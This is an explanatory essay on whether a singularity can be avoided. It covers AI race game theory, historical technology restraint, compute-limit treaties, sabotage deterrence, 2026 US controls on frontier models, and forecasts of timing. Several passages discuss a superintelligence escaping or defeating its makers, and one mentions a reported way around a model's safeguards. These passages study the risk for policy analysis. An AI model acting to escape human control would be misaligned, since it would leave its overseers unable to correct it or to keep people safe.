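In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe gave a more general account of competition, which he called military–economic adaptationism. Societies can choose their technologies, but military and economic competition limits which choices last. A kingdom that rejects firearms may keep to that decision only until a neighbour with firearms invades. Choice can therefore matter a great deal in one place over a few decades, even though the long-run pattern across many societies looks as if nobody had chosen it.

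Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that countries adopt new technology partly to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion, and that leaders do more to speed up adoption when competition between countries is more intense. If they are right, competitive pressure to adopt technology is real but varies over time, unlike a law of nature.

Selection also does not easily explain why countries would take the last step towards a singularity. It works after societies have made their choices, when those that chose badly lose out to others. That can explain why countries adopt ever better automation, but if a technology destroyed everyone the first time someone used it, no society would survive for competition to favour. Whether countries would take that step depends on what they expect beforehand, which is easier to study with a game-theoretic model.

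### A race between two countries

Suppose two countries each decide once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to build a superintelligence. The country that builds one first gains 10 and the other loses 10. If neither builds, nothing changes. With probability *d*, the first superintelligence causes a disaster that reduces both countries' payoffs by 100. If both build, they are equally likely to finish first, and the risk of disaster is the same as if only one did. Both countries agree on these numbers and care about nothing else.

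These are one country's average payoffs.

| | Rival abstains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Build** | 10 − 110*d* | −100*d* |
| **Abstain** | 0 | −10 − 90*d* |

Building alone brings 10 with probability 1 − *d* and −100 with probability *d*, which averages to 10 − 110*d*. This is positive if *d* is below 1/11, or about 9 percent, so building is then better than abstaining even if the rival abstains. It is also better if the rival builds, because a country that abstains faces the same disaster and has no chance of winning. Since building is better whatever the rival does, both countries build, and both do worse than if neither had. This situation is called a prisoner's dilemma.

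If *d* is above 1/11, a country that expects its rival to abstain should abstain too, but one that expects its rival to build should still build. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, meaning neither country gains by changing its choice alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. If one country could prove that it had stopped, the other would want to stop as well, so a ban would do more than change who builds first.

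The next table shows how much a country must trust its rival for restraint to make sense. A country does better by abstaining only if the probability that its rival will build is no higher than the figure in the last column.

| Risk of disaster | Build alone | Both build | Abstain alone | Highest tolerable chance that the rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5 | −5 | −14.5 | none |
| 10% | −1 | −10 | −19 | 10% |
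| 20% | −12 | −20 | −28 | 60% |
| 50% | −45 | −50 | −55 | 90% |

When the risk is just above the threshold, a country can abstain only if it is almost certain that its rival will too. At a risk of 20 percent, it can abstain even if it thinks the rival will probably build.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* works out the same kind of game in general form. Restraint makes sense only if the risk of disaster exceeds a threshold, which equals the value of winning divided by the sum of that value and the harm from disaster. Ash had claimed that the risk must be "well north of 50%", but the threshold reaches 50 percent only if winning is at least as good as disaster is bad. Some leaders may see it that way, and one reader of the post points out that a person who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might value winning enormously.

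Actual estimates of the risk are close to the 9 percent threshold. According to the post, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 percent or more. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome.

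The post also correctly stresses that the threshold does not depend on how bad falling behind would be. But this does greatly affect how much a country needs to trust its rival. If falling behind were as bad as the disaster, at −100, the highest tolerable chance that the rival builds would drop from 60 to 21 percent when *d* is 20 percent. Two governments that are very afraid of falling behind can therefore end up racing even when both would prefer restraint.

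Disagreement about the risk is probably a bigger problem. Suppose one country puts the risk at 5 percent and the other at 20. The first will build regardless of what the second does. The second would prefer mutual restraint, but it can see the first will build, and building gives it −20 rather than −28, so it builds too. Vinge's argument is strong in this case, because a single unworried competitor is enough to start a race.

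### What racing does to safety

The game treats the risk of disaster as fixed, but competitors can raise it by cutting corners on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) studied how much safety they would sacrifice.

In the model, each of *n* teams has a random level of capability between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

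Suppose none of the *n* teams knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety *s* by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more than losing. But the team also adds a risk of *ε* in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The expected gain and loss balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so the risk of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is larger than *en*.

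If the teams know each other's capabilities, only the gap between the best two, Δ, matters. To win, the runner-up has to set its safety more than Δ below the leader's. It would rather lose than do this if the leader's safety is no higher than Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses that level, which means a narrower lead results in less safety.

The formulas give these risks of disaster when *μ* is 1, a value at which dropping all precautions can make up for the largest possible gap in capability.

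| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity increase the risk here. Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because teams that know they are weak, or that a rival is close behind, have a reason to take risks. Extra teams can reduce the risk in one situation, when each team knows only its own capability and *μ* is high, because the winner is then less likely to be one of the weak teams that take risks.

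These numbers are alarming, but they can't show that a race will happen, because no team in the model can stay out of it, and even a team that takes every precaution still builds the AI. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) object that the model doesn't explain why the players invest at all. Their own model lets countries choose between a normal and an accelerated pace, but it also assumes that exactly one country will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thought in most work. The best outcome is still a race, but a slower one.

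Roussel and colleagues let countries choose between racing, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and pausing for maximum safety. They also let the harm from catastrophe exceed the value of winning. This is less of a departure from Armstrong and colleagues than the paper suggests, because only the relative distances between outcomes affect a player's choices, so a worse disaster has the same effect as lower enmity. For example, the payoffs of 10, −10 and −100 in the two-country game correspond to an enmity of only 0.18.

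The more important change is that the countries can be unequal. When two evenly matched countries compete in a winner-takes-all contest with little technical uncertainty, Roussel and colleagues' formulas imply that both race if the harm from a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win, and both pause if it is more than about 8.9 times that value. Between those thresholds, the outcome depends on trust. If one country is far enough ahead to win 88 percent of the time on equal terms, and the harm is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times the value of winning, the leader pauses and the laggard races, regardless of what the other does. A responsible leader therefore can't end the race by setting an example. But a pause in this model also ends with one country winning safely, so it only delays development.

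### Whether a race defeats itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) consider the option of refusing to race. They argue against the proposal that the United States should build superintelligence before China does, in a programme like the Manhattan Project. They accept its assumptions that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival, but argue that these assumptions make a race too dangerous to enter.

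The first danger is war, because a nuclear power that expects its deterrent to stop working has a reason to attack its rival's data centres and chip factories while it still can. Secrecy doesn't solve this, since a rival that can't steal the research is more tempted to attack. If spies do steal it, the lead disappears. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

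A country that avoids war may still lose control of its AI system, because a system that can defeat the strongest armies can also defeat its makers. Katzke and Futerman argue that the system would give a decisive advantage only if it improved very quickly, since rivals could otherwise catch up or intervene. Such quick improvement, they argue, would leave little time to develop methods of control. Even a country that kept control would have given a handful of its officials or executives the means to overthrow its government.

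Katzke and Futerman conclude that the situation is a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both abstain and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and a lone abstainer gets 0. With these numbers, a country should abstain if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will abstain too, so monitoring could be good enough even if it were far from perfect.

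Restraint looks easy in the illustration because mutual restraint is worth far more than any other outcome. In another of their examples, which is less encouraging, the United States is about to build a superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it does not, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about survival would build, because building carries the smaller risk. It would hold back only if it believed the chance of China building was below 10 percent.

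Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that the chance of a rival racing depends partly on what the United States does, because racing makes opponents more likely to race. This effect, which a game with simultaneous choices leaves out, gives a country that wants restraint a reason to hold back early, before its own programme convinces its rival to start one.

The best reply to Katzke and Futerman is that the race may have already started. Roussel and colleagues note that in late 2025 the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) models players who must decide when to deploy AGI while a rival is already racing. Tan finds that if a disaster would hurt both players equally, whoever caused it, its size does not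 affect their decision.

In the two-country game, a country whose rival builds gets −100*d* if it also builds and −10(1 − *d*) − 100*d* if it abstains. The expected loss from disaster is the same in both cases, so building is better by 10(1 − *d*) even if the 100 becomes a million. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. The region grows as the disaster gets worse, because a worse disaster lowers the value of deploying without weakening the incentive to be first. Tan also expects smaller accidents to do little to slow the race, since the winner would still take nearly everything.

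Katzke and Futerman agree that a country should race if its rival is racing. Mutual restraint can still be stable, but fear alone won't end a race in which each side expects the other to continue. Each side would also need a reason to believe that the other was stopping.

Tan's result also assumes that the second racer adds nothing to the danger. The model by Armstrong and colleagues gives a reason to doubt this. In it, a team without rivals has no reason to cut corners on safety, so the risk is zero, but a single hostile competitor raises it to at least 50 percent when *μ* is 1. Suppose that joining the race in the two-country game raises the probability of disaster from *d* to *d* + *r*. Joining is then a mistake if *r* is larger than (1 − *d*)/10, which is 8 percentage points when *d* is 20 percent. If the loss from a disaster is 1,000 instead of 100, an increase of less than one point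 is enough, so the size of the disaster matters again.

The outcome depends on *d*. If it is 5 percent and a second racer would push the risk above 14.5 percent, each country wants to build only if the other doesn't. In the stable outcomes, exactly one country builds, so a singularity could come without a race. If *d* is 20 percent and a second racer adds more than 8 percentage points, neither country builds, whatever it expects the other to do. Tan proposes making the winner share the prize, which would further reduce the added risk needed to keep both countries from building. If winning were worth only 2 and falling behind meant losing only 2, an added 1.6 points would be enough.

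## Whether people can refuse a technology within their reach

Researchers can use game theory to work out when rivals should hold back from a dangerous technology, but not whether governments and companies actually do. Vinge's argument implies that they won't if the technology gives its owner an advantage. One way to test this is to look for valuable technologies that people could have pursued but didn't.

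### Technologies people left alone

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, collects cases of people refusing a technology within their reach. It counts a technology as resisted if someone might have expected to gain substantial value from it but held back out of concern for harms that would mostly fall on others. A company that drops a drug because it fears lawsuits would not qualify, since the lawsuits would harm the company itself.

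The researchers found candidate cases by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then studied the promising ones. These cases can show that people sometimes refuse a technology, but not how often, because nobody chose the cases at random or counted the failures. One reader made this complaint in a comment on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, a 2023 post by Jeffrey Heninger, who did the case studies. The reader thought failed bans tend to involve things that people can make cheaply and without detection.

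Heninger completed three studies of technologies that people have held back from despite strong incentives: COVID-19 challenge trials, nuclear power and geoengineering. Challenge trials, which deliberately infect volunteers, might have brought vaccines forward by a month or more. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the losses from not running them at $1 trillion to $10 trillion and at least 100,000 lives. Geoengineering would cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. According to the geoengineering study in AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), it would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and bring about a thousand times as much in benefits by mid-century. Governments hold back because nobody has shown that the risks are small, partly because scientists and environmental groups oppose the experiments.

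These sums probably overstate the temptation. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* lists who would have received the money as the biggest doubt. Having a vaccine two months earlier would have saved many lives, but Pfizer might have earned little more. The real temptation may have been nearer $10 billion than $1 trillion.

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) gives a longer list with less research behind each entry. For about three decades, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace also points out that economic forces can be weak even when nobody objects to a technology. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to make a drug from it until 1939.

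People do forgo useful things, sometimes for decades. Vinge's claim is harder to refute because it concerns advantages over a rival, and a country that skips challenge trials doesn't give its enemies a weapon. To judge whether restraint could survive a real rivalry, it helps to compare past cases by how large the advantage was, how easily outsiders could see the activity, how few suppliers it depended on and how long the restraint lasted.

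### Edited embryos

Heritable gene editing makes changes to an embryo's DNA that the resulting person can pass on. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in an attempt to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Grace finds it notable that countries barely pursue human cloning or gene editing, even though they have not explicitly coordinated and these technologies might make them more competitive.

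Restraint has mostly held since the editing tool CRISPR appeared in 2012, and for cloning since the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996, although this case looks unpromising on two of the four questions. The work can be done in an ordinary fertility clinic, many laboratories have the skills, and the world learned of He's experiment only after the twins were born.

The most likely explanation is that the advantage is small and slow to arrive. Parents who want to avoid passing on an inherited disease can usually have doctors screen their embryos instead. A government that wanted more intelligent citizens would have to wait twenty years for them to grow up, and nobody knows which edits to make because intelligence depends on thousands of genetic variants. A scientist who edits embryos anyway risks a career and possibly prison. The case shows that a taboo can work across borders without a treaty,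 but this taboo has never been tested against a strong incentive.

### Germ weapons

The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, and a 1972 convention banned their development, production and stockpiling. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992. AI Impacts calls this programme the best example of a government doing in secret what most people consider unethical.

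Many countries could make biological weapons in buildings that look like vaccine factories, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Such weapons gave a nuclear power only a modest military advantage, because germs act slowly and can infect the side that uses them. The Soviet Union's violation is more worrying because it hardly needed the weapons. The United States has nevertheless gone without them for 57 years, because it had other ways to deter an attack and didn't need to trust Moscow to comply.

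None of the three original signatories of the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere (the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain) has tested a weapon above ground since. A treaty can hold if cheating is easy to detect, as it is here because fallout drifts across borders, but it does little about countries that stay outside it. France and China did not sign, and they tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

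### Nuclear reactors

The nuclear power study in AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) describes four kinds of country. France embraced reactors and gets 70 percent of its electricity from them. Italy voted against them in 1987 and again in 2011, with 94 percent opposed. Germany decided to close its plants after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan. The United States never banned them, but its safety regulator kept adding rules. Reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s and took 2.4 times as long to build. American companies never completed a reactor begun between 1978 and 2013.

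Heninger estimates what Americans gave up as a result. A fifth of American electricity is about 800 terawatt-hours a year. If reactors under better rules could supply it for $20 less per megawatt-hour than coal, the saving would be $16 billion a year, about 4 percent of what Americans spend on electricity. Coal kills about 25 people per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution, so the switch would also prevent some 20,000 deaths a year. But natural gas has become so cheap that replacing it with nuclear power would save almost nothing directly. American utilities therefore had a good alternative to nuclear power, and most of the benefit they passed up would have been to other people's health.

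Nuclear reactors were easy to regulate because they are impossible to hide and few companies can build them. Restraint in building them has lasted about 45 years in the United States and almost 40 in Italy. It slowed innovation worldwide, even though not every country took part. Heninger observes that new reactors in China still use designs from before 1970. Most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and when regulation destroys such a cluster, it usually doesn't reappear in another country.

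The United States let its nuclear reactor industry decline, which lost it money and cleaner air, but throughout that decline it kept its nuclear weapons, whose absence a rival could have exploited. This is probably the best historical evidence for Vinge's view that competition keeps people from giving up a powerful technology.

### Superintelligence by the same four questions

The advantage from superintelligence would be far larger than in any of these cases, and one company or country could capture it more easily. Grace replies that a superintelligence that would probably destroy its makers is worth less than nothing to them, so no one has a deep economic incentive to build it. This argument can deter only people who believe in the danger, and one unworried competitor can start a race.

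Efforts to build superintelligence are partly visible. The data centres are enormous and use as much power as a city, but AI Impacts notes that a data centre training a new AI may be hard to distinguish from one updating a search engine. An idea for a better algorithm leaves no trace.

The small number of suppliers is the most encouraging sign that people could refuse the technology. Heninger points out that several stages of the chip supply chain each have only one or a few companies in the world that can do cutting-edge work. Research talent is more widely spread, though still scarce.

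Restraint on AI has not begun, and AI is already past the stage at which a taboo among scientists works best. After the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering in 2006, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold within two years. AI already has a huge literature and many people who have staked their careers on it.

A partial ban may also work less well on superintelligence than on nuclear reactors. If the danger from reactors is roughly proportional to their number, a country that prevents most of them prevents most of the danger. But a ban that stops nine out of ten superintelligence projects may do little more than delay the danger if a single superintelligence can endanger everyone.

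### Bans and inspections

In October 2025 the Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely and under control, and the public strongly supports it. Tens of thousands of people signed. The statement does not explain how anyone would enforce the ban.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a detailed proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls for a coalition led by the United States and China to limit the total number of calculations used to train a model. Developers could train freely below 10^22 calculations, would need approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and could not go above 10^24. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24, or about four times the limit.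 People could keep using existing models.

To enforce the limits, the coalition would trace existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work and whistleblowers, and track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their top speed, they would need about two weeks to reach the lower limit and about four years to reach the upper one, so a small hidden cluster would be of little use. At the monitored sites, inspectors would check whether chips were running existing models or training new ones.

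The draft also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues dislike this ban but consider it necessary because better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability to about a third each year. After five years at that rate, 16 chips could do in six days what now takes them four years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about two years' worth of computing by itself. Officials would enforce the research ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, which is more feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills. Heninger adds that algorithms would improve more slowly during a long pause, as money and talent moved elsewhere.

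This reply is reasonable when humans do the research, but AI now does some of it. The draft warns that if a model can substantially automate AI development, controlling training is no longer enough and governments must also control how people run existing models, which is far more invasive. METR's finding that AI had probably helped to double Anthropic's pace by October 2026 suggests that models are close to this point or already past it. An agreement on the 2025 terms might therefore leave existing models, the most important tool for breaking it, available to everyone.

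Countries might also leave the agreement. The draft lets existing chips keep running, so a government that left could quickly start a large training run. If the chips and the factories that make them were destroyed, it would then need perhaps a decade or more, but Scher and colleagues judge the cost too high. They rely instead on sanctions and, as a last resort, on action to disrupt the project. They concede that the political will for any of this does not yet exist, and propose to build up to it in stages.

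Opinion on verification has moved somewhat in their favour. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) also argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a voluntary moratorium would fail because armies want the capabilities that would trigger it, such as hacking, and because without verification each side would assume the other was continuing in secret. The paper proposes a standoff it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

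A country that sees a rival trying to build superintelligence faces a grave threat whether the rival keeps control of the machine or loses it, so it has a reason to wreck the project. It could begin with spying, then have insiders or hackers secretly spoil the training, then openly attack the cooling or power supply, and finally bomb the data centre. The rival can't easily protect itself, because putting a large data centre underground takes three to five times as long as building a normal one and brings the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars. A rival that expects such attacks therefore doesn't try to build superintelligence.

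In the simple game between two countries, a country that abstains lets its rival win. If it can make sure that nobody wins, it no longer has to choose between racing and losing. The threat of attack also gives each side a reason to accept inspections, since a country that can prove its data centres are harmless is less likely to be attacked.

The weak point is deciding when to strike. Hendrycks and colleagues are most worried about AI research that runs entirely without people, but companies are approaching that gradually, through ordinary commercial work, so there is no clear moment at which a government should risk a war. Waiting for certainty may leave it too late to act, but a government that strikes early may bomb a data centre used only to answer customers' questions.

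*Against racing to AGI* regards deterrence as promising but raises two further problems. Deterrence could slow AI down without stopping it permanently, and it could lead to military escalation, especially if developers learned to resist hacking and missiles became the only credible threat. Hendrycks and colleagues accept the first point. They expect the standoff to delay superintelligence and do not intend it to last for decades.

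### What the United States stopped in 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for reviewing the most advanced AI models and expressly ruled out a licensing requirement. According to an analysis in Just Security, courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system with no basis in statute.

Ten days later the Commerce Department instead used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It thought the flaw was too minor to justify a recall, but disabled both models for every customer to comply.

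The government lifted the controls on June 30, and the company began restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) reports that the models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days.

On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and in July it reportedly received approval for a general release. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the arrangement voluntary in name only and objects that Congress never explicitly authorised it. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still secret in October.

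These events show that governments have power over AI companies. With one letter, the administration took a product away from hundreds of millions of people within hours, in the country with the most to lose from falling behind. Three days after OpenAI's limited release, RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such limits could hand Chinese rivals a victory. Vinge's argument implies that fear of this outcome should have kept the administration from imposing them. The administration may have had motives other than safety. A critic in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that the order had more to do with the administration's feud with Anthropic over the military use of its models than with safety.

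However, the order targeted access. Anthropic mentioned no halt to training or research in its statement, and only the ban on foreign employees seems likely to have hindered either. METR estimates that the company's pace roughly doubled during the year that included those 18 days.

Stopping a release is also much easier than stopping a training run, because a public model has customers who notice within minutes when it disappears, and a training run has none. Release controls have to come before a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because the developer then loses control of them for good, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. A company barred from selling its best model can still use it to build the next one. A long ban on sales would eventually slow research by cutting off revenue, but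 to stop research directly, a government would need something like the chip counts and inspections in the draft agreement.

### Delay and prevention

Vinge's claim that the singularity will happen if it can has no deadline, so a singularity after a fifty-year pause would be consistent with it. Grace suspects that people who worry about AI tend to treat any delay short of forever as no delay at all, and calls this a bad mental habit.

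How long a pause could last depends on who takes part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only China joined, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years to catch up. Only a pause that covered everyone could last for decades. Heninger finds that most historical pauses have lasted about fifty years, which is some evidence that a pause could last a century but very little that one could last a millennium.

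Delaying a technology by a few decades could be enough to change the outcome. Suppose that a superintelligence built today would have a 20 percent chance of causing human extinction, and that fifty years of safety research would halve that risk. Waiting would then raise humanity's chance of survival from 80 to 90 percent, minus the risk of extinction from other causes in the meantime. Heninger cites Ord's estimate of about 1 in 30 for existential risk from biology over the next century, which is about 1.7 percent over fifty years. If that were the only other danger, waiting would give humanity about an 88 percent chance of survival.

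The answer changes if the world without superintelligence is very dangerous. Heninger argues against the writer Scott Alexander, who expects a future without AI to be "short and grim". If the chance of catastrophe from other dangers were 50 percent per century, humanity would have a 71 percent chance of surviving the pause and a 64 percent chance of surviving both the pause and superintelligence. With the other numbers unchanged, waiting is better as long as that chance of catastrophe stays below about 21 percent per century. The calculation is generous to the case for building now, because it assumes that a safe superintelligence would immediately end every other danger.

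It also counts only extinction. One reader replied to Heninger that during a fifty-year delay most of the people he loves would die of old age, and that a superintelligence might have saved them. But if superintelligence would be fatal whenever it arrived, the delay would give billions of people the chance to live out their lives.

A delay is most useful if people prepare during it. The draft agreement would lift its restrictions once safety researchers had a record of solving such problems over many years, experts agreed that their methods work, and a single internationally monitored project could proceed with caution. Governments could also use the time to take precautions that don't depend on AI going well, such as starting settlements off Earth, which may take longer to establish than any pause so far has lasted. If chips accumulate during a pause and nobody learns how to control a superintelligence,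 the pause could be worse than none, because the race would resume with far more computing power once the agreement collapsed.

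## Forecasts of when a singularity would come

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his University of Illinois colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published an equation in which the world's population becomes infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and about 8.3 billion people are alive. The equation had closely fitted nearly two thousand years of population data, a far longer record than any AI forecasters have.

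### The population curve

Von Foerster and his colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted this curve to them:

*N* = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

Here *N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. This formula is the growth equation with *e* close to 1, so each doubling takes about half the time left before the final date. In 2000, for example, 26.87 years remained. Raising 26.87 to the power 0.99 gives 26.0, and dividing 179 billion by 26.0 gives a population of 6.9 billion.

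| Year | Curve (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

The curve's typical error on the historical data was about 7 percent, and the final date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. The three scientists also calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years from the data of his time, Elizabeth I to within 110 years from hers, and Napoleon to within 30 from his.

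Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that animals compete for food and space, so their numbers grow more slowly as they become crowded. People communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at overcoming natural dangers and grow faster. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* reported that von Foerster did not expect an infinite number of people. He wanted governments to bring the birth rate down to a little over two children per family.

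The world's population stayed above the curve for more than thirty years. Stuart Umpleby, a systems scientist at George Washington University, lists a 1987 item in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The mathematician Brad Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026* that the population was still above the curve in 1994, halfway to the final date. But the growth rate had peaked at a little over 2 percent a year in the 1960s. By the mid-1970s the population was growing more slowly than the curve required, though its earlier lead kept it above the curve for another twenty years. The curve required growth of 3.7 percent a year by 2000 and 14 percent by 2020. Actual growth is now below 1 percent.

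*End of the world in 2026?*, an online explanation of the model, attributes the model's failure to its lack of any limit on resources. Limited resources are a good reason to expect the curve to fail eventually, but they don't explain the timing, because food per person was rising when population growth slowed. Scott Alexander's *1960* (2019) gives a better explanation. More people produced more technology, and more technology supported more people, until families that were richer, better educated and able to use contraception chose to have fewer children. Women had about five children each in the early 1960s and have a little over two today.

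Chalmers thought a lack of motivation was the most likely thing to stop an intelligence explosion, and something similar stopped this one. Alexander says AI might restore the link between money and the number of researchers, because money could then add researchers without waiting for people to be born and educated. If so, very fast growth could resume, though this gives no date for it.

The forecast date is the point where a fitted curve reaches infinity. Any such curve must fail before that date, and a good fit to the past does not show how long before. The same data can also fit quite different dates. *End of the world in 2026?* suggests trying a final date near 2100 with an exponent of 1.17, which also fits reasonably well.

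Others have since fitted similar curves. In 2001 the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette used population, economic output and stock prices to estimate a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years. They knew that population growth had already peaked, and took the date to mark a change to a different kind of growth. In 2020 the economist David Roodman fitted a model with random shocks to twelve thousand years of world economic output. In half of its simulated futures, output became infinite by 2047. Roodman did not take the infinity literally either, but he thought it would be a mistake to dismiss it because it might be a sign that the world economy is less stable than it looks.

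### Vinge, Kurzweil and the events they dated

People who base their forecasts on computing usually predict when a particular kind of machine will be built. Good wrote in 1965 that someone would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but no one did.

In 1993 Vinge expected the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and he expected the human era to end shortly after such intelligence was created. Believers in AI had been promising results "within thirty years" for about thirty years, so he also gave fixed dates, saying he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence was created before 2005 or after 2030. It was not created before 2005, and 2030 is still four years away.

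In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil set the singularity at 2045, though he expected human-level machines by 2029. He predicted that by 2045 the machine intelligence created in a single year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. Vinge's singularity requires only a mind that surpasses people. On Kurzweil's timetable that would probably happen much nearer to 2029 than to 2045, so the two men disagree less than their best-known dates suggest.

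The same confusion is common today. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Mapping Ignorance's *We are not ‘in the singularity’ with AI* (2026) disputes this. Altman is wrong by Vinge's 2007 definition, because no machine yet surpasses people in every intellectual dimension. The claim is much easier to defend if it means only that AI has begun to speed up its own development.

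Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes several events that a forecast might date, including the arrival of an AI system with a particular ability, a large effect on the physical world, the end of human involvement in AI research, and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Any two of these could be years apart. For example, a machine might take over AI research well before it can run a factory.

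### The length of tasks

Many recent forecasts start from METR's time horizon measure. METR gives people and AI models the same tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long a task takes skilled people when the model has a 50 percent chance of completing it. A model with a ten-hour horizon may finish a ten-hour task in minutes, and may fail at a task that takes a person five minutes.

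According to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. If that pace continued, the horizon would reach a working month (about 167 hours) in September 2027 and a working year (2,000 hours) in autumn 2028.

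*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the average pace from 2019 to 2025 at about one doubling every seven months. At that pace, AI would not reach the working-year mark until mid-2030.

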